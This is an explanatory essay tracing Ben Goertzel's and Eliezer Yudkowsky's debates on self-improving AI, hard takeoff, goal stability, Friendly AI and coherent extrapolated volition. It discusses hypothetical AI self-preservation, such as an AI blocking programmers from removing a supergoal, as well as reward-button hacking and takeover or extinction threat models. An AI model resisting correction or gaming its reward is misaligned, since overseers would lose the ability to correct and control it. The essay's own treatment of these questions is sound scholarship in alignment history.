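# Ben Goertzel's disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2000 to 2026

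## How the argument began: self-improving AI, 2000 to 2002

Ben Goertzel and Eliezer Yudkowsky have been arguing about artificial intelligence since 2000. Goertzel is an American computer scientist who has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across most domains at least as well as a person. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the first organisation to work on making AGI safe. He now wants everyone to stop building it. The two have disagreed about whether researchers need a theory of safety before they build AGI, whether an AI with good goals would keep them as it rewrote itself, and whether advanced AI would probably kill everyone.

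Little of this disagreement showed at first. In 2000 both men wanted to build a mind, expected to see one fairly soon, and thought it would improve its own program until it far surpassed human beings. People in their circle called this the Singularity, a term they took from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge for the point past which we can no longer predict the course of technology. In *FW: Singularity vs. Ronald Mcdonald* (July 2001), Goertzel agreed with Yudkowsky that creating a greater-than-human intelligence was the most likely way to reach the Singularity, and objected only to making that the definition. Their argument began over engineering questions, namely what such an AI would learn first and how fast it would improve.

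### Webmind and the Singularity Institute

Goertzel was working at Webmind Inc., a New York company he had founded with friends in 1997. At its peak, 50 scientists and engineers on four continents worked on its AI. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. His program was meant to do this with a large network of nodes and links, on which many processes ran at once. Some spread attention around the network, some drew inferences, and some formed new concepts.

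Schema learning, as Goertzel called it, is the process that matters for his dispute with Yudkowsky. A schema is a small procedure. Webmind would look for a goal it was failing to meet, estimate which of its existing procedures came closest to meeting it, assemble new ones from parts that had worked before, and then cross and mutate the best of them. Webmind as a whole was also a procedure, though a very large one, so rewriting itself would be the hardest case of schema learning. The company failed in the technology slump of March 2001, before anyone could find out whether this worked. By 2002 Goertzel had a new design, Novamente, which still included schema learning.

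Yudkowsky had a plan and was confident in it, but he had no company. In *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (May 2000), he announced a long document on how to build a "seed" AI, an AI made to improve its own design and so its own intelligence. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," he told readers. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which sketched a complete path to the Singularity, he wrote that he intended to spend his life bringing it about. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

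Much of the argument took place on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky ran. The name stands for "shock level 4", the top of his scale for how startling an idea about the future is. Yudkowsky explained in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that the list usually preferred advanced topics to reviewing the basics. Members also saw themselves as doing something about the Singularity rather than just forecasting it. When Goertzel spoke well of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Yudkowsky replied at length in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002) that Kurzweil was merely a man with an idea, whereas "we are people with a cause."

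The two had also met in person. In his 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to maybe stop, or at least think very hard about safety. During the visit, he says, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language Yudkowsky was developing to create AGI himself. Goertzel presents this as an early example of a contradiction he has seen in Yudkowsky ever since.

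This account is one man's recollection after 25 years, written as part of a polemic, and messages from the time support only part of it. Yudkowsky certainly meant to build AGI and to use Flare for it, although *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) calls Flare a more powerful tool and denies that it would determine the AI's design. But when he wrote in October 2000 about what he hoped to get from Goertzel, he did not mention stopping.

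Whatever happened between them at Webmind, Goertzel came away admiring Yudkowsky. In June 2001 the Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a nearly book-length account of how to design an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. In a quote printed at the front, Goertzel called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years."

### Years or minutes

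Their first clear disagreement was about how quickly AI would grow smarter. In *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (24 October 2000), Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel had read his design document and that the two had traded comments on SL4. He wrote that Goertzel seemed to imagine a Friendly AI that grew smarter slowly and still operated within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise in intelligence was more likely, or else that it made sense to "overdesign" for one.

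That seems to have been a fair account of Goertzel's view. Three weeks earlier he had posted part of a forthcoming book to SL4, and Brian Atkins, the other founder of the Singularity Institute, forwarded it to other readers in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* (2000). In it Goertzel imagined a society of Webminds on the internet that served customers, paid one another for intelligent answers and shunned any that behaved selfishly. He thought they might be able to rewrite their own code "in a decade or so". He was not very worried that an AI would turn evil of its own accord, since it would grow up being useful to people rather than among predators and prey. He worried more about evil humans using AI.

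Goertzel could have granted Yudkowsky's fallback request without changing his forecast. A safety design that holds up under a very fast rise should also hold up under a slow one, but a design made for a slow rise may not survive a fast one. A day after Yudkowsky's message, the writer Damien Broderick suggested that mainstream AI researchers would find such precautions premature, like fitting horse-drawn buggies with windshields for the sound barrier. Yudkowsky replied in a second message, *Re: 'friendly AI' research* (2000), in effect rejecting the comparison because buggies do not improve themselves.

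By the next year each man had a fairly definite idea of the steps that would lead to self-improving AI. Goertzel listed four in April 2001. First, someone would build a fairly intelligent AI that people could talk to and teach. Second, they would teach it programming. Third, it would start to write and improve simple programs. Fourth, and only after gaining real experience of software engineering, mathematics and AI, it would begin to improve itself, "at which point the hard takeoff begins." Even from that point, he expected the rise to superhuman intelligence to take "a few years, not minutes."

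Goertzel suspected that Yudkowsky wanted self-modification to come much earlier, as the way to reach the first fairly intelligent AI, and he was not completely sure this was wrong. But he saw no good way to do it. A small program that modifies itself is easy to write but not intelligent. An intelligent program that runs on affordable computers needs a lot of specialised structure, which makes it hard for anyone to improve, including the program itself.

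Goertzel had guessed right about Yudkowsky. In August 2001 Yudkowsky set out three stages of his own, and the first already includes an unintelligent form of self-modification, in which rules of thumb improve other rules of thumb, as in the researcher Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko. In the second stage, the AI uses general intelligence to redesign itself and moves into machine code it has created. In the third, its skills rise to human level and beyond.

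He also defined "hard takeoff" as self-improvement that needs no significant further human input and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. An AI that merely edits its own code does not qualify. He guessed that takeoff would come somewhat before the AI matched a human overall, but for safety he wanted designers to assume that it might come in either of the earlier stages. He knew how to build many things that ought to be sufficient for a takeoff, but he did not know which of them were necessary, so he could not safely promise that nothing would happen until they were all in place.

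This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that a fast rise is likely. The economist Robin Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky for some basis for his growth estimates, and Yudkowsky replied in *Re: Human AI to superhuman* (1998) that he had designed the system and was saying how he thought it would work. Goertzel's estimate of a few years also came from a design, and neither design existed as a finished system. The dates they predicted give some idea of how reliable such intuitions are. In April 2001 Goertzel thought that, with funding, a first version of Webmind was 9 to 24 months away, and that it could be rewriting its own source code a couple of years later. In *Re: When Singularity?* (2002), Yudkowsky put the Singularity between 2005 and 2020, and more probably between 2008 and 2015.

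### What counts as self-improvement

In February 2002 the two tried to define self-modification. Goertzel proposed a rough scale and used the brain to illustrate it. An ordinary human brain learns new ways of learning, but its low-level machinery is fixed. An "uber-brain" could add new neurotransmitters or change how its neurons conduct. Further along the scale, a brain might rebuild itself molecule by molecule and replace its neurons with something else.

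In *Re: Seed AI milestones* (2002), Yudkowsky accepted the scale and divided it in two. He called ordinary learning weak self-improvement and both kinds of rebuilding strong self-improvement. To explain the difference, he pasted in a passage about human culture. What people already know makes it easier to learn more, so their stock of knowledge grows roughly exponentially, but the brains doing the learning do not become more powerful. In strong self-improvement, the system doing the improving changes too, so growth need not be exponential. It could be slower than that early on and faster later.

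Goertzel had argued in 2001 that each improvement would make the AI better at improving itself, "yielding an exponential intelligence growth curve" whose exponent nobody knew. If the passage Yudkowsky pasted is right, the shape of the curve is also unknown, and past rates of human progress are a poor guide to it. That would remove one reason to expect the AI's growth to take years, but it would not be a reason to expect it to take minutes.

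### Language first or code first

The fullest exchange came in June 2002 and was about what an AI would find easy. In *RE: Seed AI* (2002), Goertzel quoted Yudkowsky passage by passage and replied to each.

Goertzel had said earlier in the thread that people would pass on ways of thinking to an AI by solving problems with it, even if they could not put those ways of thinking into words. Yudkowsky asked what algorithm was supposed to extract "abstract thought-patterns" from a record of human statements. He predicted that "nothing will happen" if Goertzel did not know in advance how this would work.

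This was Yudkowsky's general view of AI at the time. The stages he described in 2001 start with a single "choreographed" thought, for which the programmers have worked out all the machinery beforehand. He made the same case in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a chapter he wrote for a book that Goertzel was co-editing. He blamed the past failures of AI on the hope that intelligence would emerge from one simple process. He argued that a mind needs many specialised parts, and that the designers have to plan how they fit together.

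Goertzel replied that he did have a mechanism, Novamente's schema learning, and gave two examples of what it would learn. Mathematics books rarely state which tactics tend to work in which situations, so students learn this by reading proofs and asking questions about them. Programmers learn in much the same way, from other people's code and from working beside skilled programmers, and would learn much more slowly without these two sources. Yudkowsky doubted that humans learn thought-patterns from one another at all. Goertzel asked him how he would prove a complex theorem without drawing on any proof he had read.

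They then discussed whether the AI would master human language or source code first. Yudkowsky expected it to be much better at code at every point. The AI "lives right next to source code", he wrote, while human language is "in another galaxy". He argued that an AI can change a program and see at once what happens, so it gains experience quickly. Code also doesn't refer to an outside world that the AI has never seen. And the AI can find its own solutions using its own concepts, whereas language would force it to use human ones. He had taken a similar view in his 1998 essay *Singularity Analysis*, where he compared human programmers to people doing geometry without a visual cortex and supposed that an AI could perceive code directly, as we perceive space.

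Goertzel thought the reverse, that conversation would be easier for an AI than programming. He argued that conversation takes broad knowledge but mostly simple thinking, whereas programming takes long and complex inference, which is why most people cannot do it. He said nested conditions are rare in English but common in programs, and gave as an example a sentence in which every man has a dog for which every girl has a special pet name. He granted that an AI would handle logical complexity better than people do, and he was asking only for acceptable communication, not a perfect imitation of a human speaker. A year earlier, however, he had made an argument close to Yudkowsky's, writing in his *Webmind* article that programming would in many ways be easier for an internet program than weather, sex and politics, with which it would have no sensory contact.

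The order mattered because it could affect how quickly an AI went beyond human level. If an AI masters code first, it will already be an expert at redesigning itself by the time it can follow a human conversation, and it might soon go far beyond human level. If it learns language first, people will have a period in which they can talk to it and teach it before it can change much of its own workings. Goertzel had said that the gap between human level and far beyond would be smaller on Yudkowsky's route, and Yudkowsky replied, "Quite." Goertzel added that he thought Yudkowsky's approach was very unlikely to lead to a seed AI in the foreseeable future, and that he would be happy to be proved wrong.

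### The predictions and large language models

Today this can be tested on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind current chatbots and AI agents. Engineers train LLMs to predict text. At first, LLMs learn English, programming and mathematical proof in much the same way, from what people have written.

Goertzel was right and Yudkowsky was wrong about whether an AI could absorb ways of thinking from human examples. LLMs learn proof tactics from proofs and programming habits from programs, mostly without anyone spelling them out, and they now write large programs and prove new theorems. Their makers did not know in advance how this would work inside the network, and researchers still have trouble explaining it. Yudkowsky could answer, correctly, that the training method is itself a mechanism that somebody knew in advance, but in 2002 he was asking for much more. In *Levels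 of Organization*, he allowed that neural networks might help support the early stages of a designed mind, but denied that such standalone methods could substitute for intelligence.

Goertzel did not foresee the mechanism either. He expected a system that bred and reasoned about procedures while interacting with people in a shared environment. In 2001 he criticized a small Israeli rival for relying on statistical learning of language "rather than on deep cognition", but LLMs have far more in common with that rival's method than with Webmind. He had not changed his mind by 2025, when he wrote that "of course" scaled-up LLMs would not produce AGI, because they lack the cognitive architecture it needs. The question is still open, and Goertzel has an interest in the answer because he is building a competing system, Hyperon.

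The order in which AI models learned to write prose and code also favours Goertzel, though less clearly. OpenAI's GPT-2 was writing readable paragraphs in 2019, a couple of years before any model was much use as a programmer. But Yudkowsky's reasons have held up better than his prediction. A computer can run a program or check a proof automatically, so developers can let a model attempt such problems repeatedly and reward it for what works, without consulting the outside world. This is a large part of why models have since improved so fast at coding and mathematics.

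His picture of an AI with a natural grasp of its own source code does not fit LLMs. An LLM processes code as text, just as it does English. Its abilities are stored in billions of numerical weights that nobody wrote and that it has no special way to read, so it can be an excellent programmer and still have little insight into itself.

The first three of the four steps Goertzel described in 2001 match events quite well. AI models converse, have learned programming, and write and improve programs. They also help people build their successors, which is a start on the fourth step. But nobody has seen a hard takeoff in Yudkowsky's sense, a climb well past human intelligence without significant human input. So nobody knows whether one would take years or minutes, or whether learning language first would slow it down.

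## Would a good goal survive self-modification? 2002 to 2005

An AI that can rewrite any part of itself can also rewrite its goals. Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* that an AI with the right goal would not want to change it. Goertzel had praised the book warmly, but by March 2002 he doubted that this would be enough.

### The supergoal design

In Yudkowsky's design, the AI's single top goal, or supergoal, is Friendliness. Everything else it pursues is a subgoal, and a subgoal is only a belief that one thing leads to another. The AI fulfils users' requests because it predicts that this will be good for people. It improves its own program because it predicts that a more capable Friendly AI will do more good. Friendliness therefore never has to overrule another goal. If a request would lead to harm, the AI has no reason to carry it out.

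The same rule applies to self-modification. The AI predicts what it would do after a change to its code. If the change would give it unfriendly goals, it would probably do unfriendly things, which it does not now want, so it rejects the change. Yudkowsky thought nothing else would work, because an AI with full access to its code could remove any prohibition it saw no reason for. He wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He compared a lasting safeguard to a fast sorting algorithm. If someone replaced it with a slower one, the AI would eventually restore the fast one for its own reasons.

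An AI that protects its goal this well would also protect any mistake in it. If programmers gave an AI three supergoals and later tried to remove the third, the AI would predict that its future self would serve all three only if it stopped them, so it would stop them. Yudkowsky proposed making the AI uncertain about its supergoal. It would treat its description of Friendliness as a hypothesis about something outside itself, and what the programmers told it as evidence.

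He worked through the arithmetic for a simpler belief, that curiosity leads to discoveries. The AI starts 10% confident of this and thinks the programmers would hardly ever say it if it were false. When they do say it, its confidence rises to 99.9%. An AI that learned about Friendliness this way would have a reason to accept corrections even to its highest goal.

Yudkowsky had already noted a possible weak point in 2000. In *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, he pointed out that an AI's supergoal makes no difference to most of its tasks. The best way to play chess, for instance, is much the same for a friendly AI and a hostile one. The AI would learn a great deal about its subgoals, he wrote, but the top of its goal chain might remain "crystalline and brittle".

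### Small errors and shifting concepts

Goertzel raised his objection in *Novamente goal system* (March 2002), a draft section of his book on Novamente that he posted to SL4. He thought programmers could make Novamente imitate Yudkowsky's hierarchy by keeping a node for Friendliness constantly active and encouraging the system to treat its other goals as subgoals of that one, but he was not convinced that the arrangement would last.

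An AI that modifies itself to stay Friendly might make a small mistake that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, and it would then use that worse judgement in its next modification. Goertzel thought such a mistake was "almost inevitable" sooner or later, and he asked how likely these mistakes were to build up. Yudkowsky seemed to expect that an AI clever enough to redesign itself would make too few of them to matter, but Goertzel was less sure.

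The goal could also drift without the AI making any mistake. Goertzel held that every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its links to other concepts. For example, what an AI counts as harming a person depends on its concept of a person. A major redesign will change many of these links, so the AI could leave its Friendliness node unchanged and still come to mean something else by it. For the same reason, he saw little hope in giving the AI a second goal of never changing its concept of Friendliness. An advanced AI might discover a way to keep a meaning fixed, but by then the meaning might already have changed.

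The best remedy Goertzel suggested was constant contact with friendly humans. People who talk to each other a lot tend to keep the same definitions, so an AI that belonged to a human community might keep a human idea of friendliness. He did not present this as a cure. It would probably work least well when it was most needed, because an AI far more intelligent than people might have little reason to adopt their definitions.

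Neither man put numbers on the risk, but some invented ones make the disagreement clearer. If each rewrite had a 1% chance of corrupting the goal, and a corrupted goal stayed corrupted, the goal would have a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of surviving 100 rewrites and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. If the AI repaired 99% of these errors, the risk per rewrite would fall to 0.01%, and the goal would have about a 95% chance of surviving 500 rewrites. If the AI repaired none of them, but each rewrite made it careful enough to halve the risk of the next, the goal would have about a 98% chance of surviving any number of rewrites.

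Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether anyone could expect repair as good as this. Errors in the goal itself pose a special difficulty, because an AI has to check its idea of Friendliness partly by using that same idea, whereas it can find out that a sorting algorithm is slow by timing it.

Yudkowsky explained in June 2002 how he hoped to get around this. The AI would have many overlapping ways to recognise a moral mistake, so that others might catch what a faulty one missed. Programmers could put a copy on isolated hardware, test it until it failed, and then teach the AI what would have prevented the failure. They would also teach it to recognise signs that they had built it wrongly, such as their own horror at its plans. An AI that wrongly went along with its programmers could probably recover later, but one that wrongly defied them might not.

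He accepted that enough simultaneous errors could break any system. But he felt "tentatively ready" to call his design "structurally inescapable", because in every failure he could imagine, the AI should be able to see that something was wrong.

This redundancy would help a great deal if the checks failed independently, but they might not if Goertzel was right about concepts. A change in the AI's concept of "person" could affect most of its moral checks at once, and they would still give consistent results. Nobody had built such a system, so nobody had any idea what its repair rate would be.

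### Random drift or deliberate improvement

In May 2002 Goertzel argued that researchers could not really study the stability of an AI's goals until they had AIs of about chimpanzee intelligence to experiment with. He compared an AI's goal system to the weather. People had debated the stability of weather systems from general principles until the 1970s, when the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known. Goertzel thought intuitions about the stability of goals were just as likely to be wrong as intuitions about the weather had been.

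Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong way to look at a Friendly AI. A mind trying to improve itself makes choices, he argued, and anyone who sees only random drift will miss "the forces that make it more than random drift". He did not think these forces would appear by themselves, so the designers would have to understand them well enough to build them.

Both descriptions could be true of one system. Few people can predict a strong chess program's individual moves, but anyone can predict that it will beat a beginner, because all its moves serve a fixed aim. A Friendly AI would be predictable in the same way as long as its aim stayed fixed. Goertzel was asking whether it would stay fixed, and Yudkowsky could not answer that by pointing to the AI's intelligence. He did have a good reply to the comparison with the weather, which was that a Friendly AI, unlike the weather, would be designed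 to notice when it had gone off course and correct itself.

Goertzel still believed experiments had to come first. In 2004 he suggested letting simple AIs modify themselves repeatedly to see which of their principles lasted. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky listed several ways to wipe out the human species. One was to try out AI designs until a few things worked, without necessarily understanding why, and combine them into a self-improving system.

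Both approaches had problems. An AI might keep its goals only because it was too simple to redesign itself thoroughly, and researchers would then learn little from it about a more capable one. Goertzel granted that such experiments would have limited value, because he expected a change that would make all earlier expectations obsolete. Yudkowsky's approach depended on a theory that did not exist yet. He described keeping a goal constant through self-modification as "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", and thought it much harder to specify a goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity.

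Goertzel never came to think the first problem was straightforward. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), he called it "goal drift" and wrote that he "certainly didn't answer the question".

### Abstract values at the top

In his essay *Thoughts on AI Morality*, Goertzel (2002) presented a theory about which goals would last. He believed that minds tend to organise themselves into a "dual network", a hierarchy of concepts with many links running across it. The higher concepts are more abstract, and the parts of the mind that handle them control the parts that handle more concrete ones.

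Goertzel expected that if programmers put being good to humans, a rather specific value, at the top, above more general values, the AI would soon rearrange its values into a dual network, causing "a total upheaval". He therefore wanted to start with general values at the top and teach the AI to be good to humans as one consequence of them. He conceded that the dual network was "merely an hypothesis".

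Goertzel divided the general values into easy and hard ones. He considered creating new patterns, knowing diverse patterns and preserving valuable old ones easy, because programmers could define them mathematically. They could wire these values directly into Novamente's PleasureNode, the rough equivalent of the brain's pleasure signals.

Goertzel considered valuing life and the happiness of others hard to instil, because a newborn AI would have no concept of life or happiness that programmers could connect to anything. By the time it had formed these concepts, they would be spread across a mind so complicated that tampering with them could do damage. So human teachers would have to instil the hard values by giving the AI pleasure when it was around living things and happy people. Goertzel guessed that the easy values were more likely to last, but he thought the hard ones had "at least a prayer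 of survival".

Yudkowsky answered within days. In *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* (2002), he wrote that Goertzel had confused ranking concepts by how general they are with ranking events by what leads to what. A couple saving up for a particular house have a very concrete final goal, and money, which is more abstract, is only a means to it. Yudkowsky thought that people's goals mostly involve moderately abstract categories that they can still picture, and that Friendliness could often be like this too. He also saw no great difficulty in keeping a very abstract supergoal stable if the programmers connected it to concrete examples and gave the AI feedback, even with just a yes/no button.

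Yudkowsky was right that a final goal need not be abstract. Goertzel could still be right that self-modifying minds will rearrange themselves around abstract goals, but his main evidence was that he saw the same structure "throughout mind and nature".

Under Goertzel's plan, Novamente's teachers would use its PleasureNode to teach it hard values such as compassion. But Novamente's simplest goal was to satisfy that node, and it might keep that goal and drop the compassion once it found an easier way to get the pleasure. Yudkowsky warned of a similar problem in 2004. He said an AI whose fixed goal was a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward.

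### Joy, growth and choice

In his February 2004 essay *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel proposed abstract values for the whole future. The essay is about a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, which he expected technology to bring about. He first considered maximising happiness alone, but rejected this because the result might be a universe of unending bliss with no thought or life in it. So he added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe.

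Goertzel acknowledged that "Joyous Growth", a principle that valued only happiness and growth, would not protect people. He called it "definitively un-Friendly" because humans are far from maximally happy and "basically begging to be transcended". He therefore added a third value, that sentient beings should be able to choose their own destiny, and named the result Voluntary Joyous Growth.

Choice gives people only limited protection in Goertzel's scheme, because the AI has to weigh it against happiness and growth. When two beings want incompatible things, the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall. A superintelligence that wanted to use the Earth for something else could usually argue that its choice would do so. Goertzel did say that the AI would respect individual humans' choices and include them in its calculation, but enough happiness and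 growth on the other side would outweigh them.

Goertzel decided against putting choice first, partly because people might then retreat into video games forever. He also doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living on Earth as they do now, and thought the honest course was to persuade them that the risk was worth taking. He was very fond of humanity and said he would never act against it, but he thought it much more important to leave the universe a legacy of voluntary joyous growth than for the human race to last millions of years.

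His practical argument for these values was that they would last. He thought that neither a specific rule, such as not killing humans, nor a "big messy habit-network" like human morality was likely to survive repeated self-modification. This is somewhat plausible, because an AI that comes to understand the world in new terms may have to work out again what a human is, but it can probably go on counting patterns.

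But Goertzel's objection of March 2002 also applies to abstract concepts, since "joy" and "choice" get their meaning from their links to other concepts too. In the 2004 essay he expected them to start out grounded in human feelings and later acquire "other, related groundings", so an AI could keep the principle while changing what it requires. Abstract values may also look stable only because they are harder to violate, just as a promise to stay in Europe is easier to keep than a promise to stay at home. If so, they are also less useful to people who need to know what the AI will do.

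In 2002 Goertzel had counted happiness among the hard values and the creation of patterns among the easy ones. So of his three principles, he had most reason to expect growth to last, and growth does the least to protect people. He also thought that a lust for power would probably survive self-modification, since it is simple and abstract too. If he was right, a value's durability has little to do with whether it is good for humans, and an AI is most likely to lose the parts of morality that people most need it to keep.

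### What humanity would decide

Yudkowsky wanted to preserve what he called humaneness, by which he meant the qualities people wish they had, such as compassion, rather than all the qualities they do have, which include tribalism. Goertzel replied in the same 2004 essay that the result might depend on how one added up different people's wishes. He also objected that most people believe in God and think it good that they do, whereas he thought the belief did harm and did not want to pass it on to an AI. Asking instead what wiser people would wish for would first require a standard of wisdom.

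Three months later, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he summed up as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people we wished to be. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies the same reasoning to all of humanity, and to moral questions as well as factual ones. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agreed and otherwise leave their options open.

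This partly answers Goertzel's point about God. If people believe in God only because they are mistaken about the facts, the belief would drop out once they knew more. Their own wishes about how they would like to grow would also supply the standard of wisdom. If they did not like the result, they could use the procedure to replace it with another, because Yudkowsky meant CEV only as a starting point.

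Yudkowsky scorned anyone who had "Four Great Moral Principles" for AIs and never wondered whether they might be wrong. He did not mention Goertzel, but the criticism fits Voluntary Joyous Growth well. He also argued that people have hundreds of drives, so a list of ten commandments would leave out most of what they care about, even if the AI understood all ten perfectly. The same objection applies to Goertzel's list, which had only three principles.

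CEV also weakens the argument that human values are too messy to last. The AI's goal would need only to refer accurately to what people would decide, not store all their values, and the AI could consult the evidence again each time it rewrote itself. The goal could still drift, however, if the AI changed its understanding of "people" or "decide".

In June 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that the question was what extrapolated humankind would decide, not what it would want. An AI that simply tried to satisfy human wants might alter people to make them easier to satisfy.

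Goertzel raised a further difficulty in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005). As people grow wiser, they might end up in one of a few very different moral outlooks, depending heavily on their surroundings. He was not comfortable with choosing the outlook that most people would reach on average, or with letting a "Last Judge" approve or reject the result. Yudkowsky had already acknowledged that starting CEV in different ways might lead to different results.

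In Goertzel's alternative, a machine would extrapolate humanity's wishes and people would study the result together. The machine would then extrapolate the wishes of the people who had studied it, and the cycle would repeat. If the results largely agreed for several rounds in a row, people could begin to trust them. Goertzel liked this because it gave living people a part in deciding their own fate.

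Agreement between rounds would not prove the machine right, though, because people might come to agree with it from years of reading its conclusions. Those years would also have to pass before anyone built a superintelligence with other goals. Goertzel thought an accurate extrapolator would be much harder to build than a superhuman AI, and said he offered the scheme mainly for "intellectual stimulation and amusement".

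Goertzel proposed a more practical version in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010). The AI would start from what people actually want and believe, and look for a compact, logically consistent set of goals that captured it. According to an article of the same name on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, Goertzel meant it to be easier to formalise and test than CEV, and did not claim it would make an AI provably Friendly.

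One of his reasons came from an experiment in which, according to the Alignment Forum's summary, he tried repairing a reasoning program's inconsistent beliefs step by step and found that it could end up with very different beliefs. He feared that CEV might do the same to human values. He preferred to let people work through their own inconsistencies, even if the AI kept more of their bad qualities as a result. This would also give the AI a goal full of human particulars, the kind of goal he had said in 2004 was unlikely to survive self-modification.

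## Colleagues, then public critics: 2006 to 2015

In June 2002 Yudkowsky was still quite confident in his design for a Friendly AI, but by the end of that year he had decided that he did not know how to build one. He described this change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008).

He wrote that he changed his mind after looking back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and working out what it would have done. He had always claimed to allow for the risk of a fundamental mistake, and he had careful arguments for going ahead anyway. He now saw that the mistake would have killed him even if the arguments were good. He also stopped measuring himself against other projects, since even the best one in the field might not be good enough. He compared going ahead to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine. People can think of many clever reasons to take the step, but he concluded that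 he should have stayed where he was until he knew the ground was safe.

Two AGI researchers answered in the comments. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer than the first powerful AGI, so the careful group would probably come second and have little effect on the future. Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI was a kind of AGI research that ruled out large parts of the design space as unstable. Goertzel's comment was milder and addressed Yudkowsky's complaint that the field had no concept for someone who meant to build AGI and was still working out how. Goertzel said that the field did have one, and usually called it "theoretical AI research".

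Legg had found a real difficulty, but it doesn't justify building AGI carelessly. If unsafe AGI kills everyone, who builds it first doesn't matter. Someone who agreed with both men would want to stop everyone from building AGI, a position Yudkowsky adopted only later.

### Director of Research

In 2008, while Yudkowsky was explaining why he was not ready to write code, his Singularity Institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente LLC, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project based on Novamente's software. Goertzel became the institute's Director of Research, although by his own account OpenCog was the only research he directed there. His relationship with the institute weakened when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader. After the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser.

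He gave these details in an October 2010 blog post, which the IEET, a futurist think tank, also published on its website. His 2025 essay dates the job to the early 2000s. The 2010 version is more credible, since he wrote it soon after the events and tied the title to the funding of OpenCog. Goertzel therefore held the post after Yudkowsky had turned against building AGI without a theory of safety, so the two men's organisations were working together despite that disagreement.

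### The Scary Idea

Goertzel wrote the 2010 post to answer some of the Singularity Institute's admirers. When he had blogged about his work on OpenCog, they had filled the comments with hopes that he would fail, so that he wouldn't kill everybody. One of them compared building AGI without being completely sure it was safe to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the belief behind these comments, the belief that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to cause an involuntary end to the human race.

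Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity, and thought that nanotechnology and biotechnology could too, but he disputed that AGI was "highly likely" to do so. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for that claim, so in the post he assembled one from four premises. He granted that the argument made sense if one accepted the premises.

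The first premise is that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this reasonably plausible. He thought great intelligence might give an AI a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage it from crushing other beings, but he was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

According to the second premise, human values are so complex and fragile that an AGI with only roughly human values would soon lose its respect for ours. Goertzel thought our values were fairly robust, because they have changed over time and already take many forms. But everyone who has held those values so far has had a human brain, so this is weak evidence about how an approximate copy of them would develop in a different kind of mind.

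The third premise is that a hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and that people would have little hope of stopping it. Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He was more confident that there would be warning. He thought an AGI would first have to show very obviously that it had the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress towards that level to be somewhat gradual.

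Finally, the argument assumes that a hard takeoff would very probably end badly unless it began from a provably Friendly design. Goertzel had no strong sense of this probability either. He thought it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early versions.

These objections defeat the Scary Idea as he stated it, but they are compatible with a great deal of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a hard takeoff has a 50% chance of happening and that half of all hard takeoffs would kill everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is then 25%. Someone who accepted those figures would reject the Scary Idea and still have an excellent reason not to build AGI.

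Goertzel argued for building AGI anyway because waiting would do harm. People were dying every day from diseases that AGI might cure, and he joked that if his critics could accuse him of the Holocaust, he could accuse them of killing his grandmother. He also suspected that humanity would need AGI's help to survive its other inventions. As in 2000, he worried more about nasty people misusing AI than about the AI itself.

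### What "provably safe" could mean

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He argued that a mathematical proof applies to the real world only under certain assumptions, and somebody has to decide which assumptions are reasonable. He added that no proof could rule out aliens waiting to eat humans once humanity reached an IQ of 333, and that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories.

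The objection about aliens is weak because it would apply equally to a proof that a bridge will stand. Engineers still find such proofs useful because they rule out particular ways of failing. Goertzel had two better objections. First, a proof that an AGI will always pursue some goal G is useful only if G matches what people mean by safety, and nobody knew how to express that mathematically. He also suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic computers would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might keep its original goals as it modified itself, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

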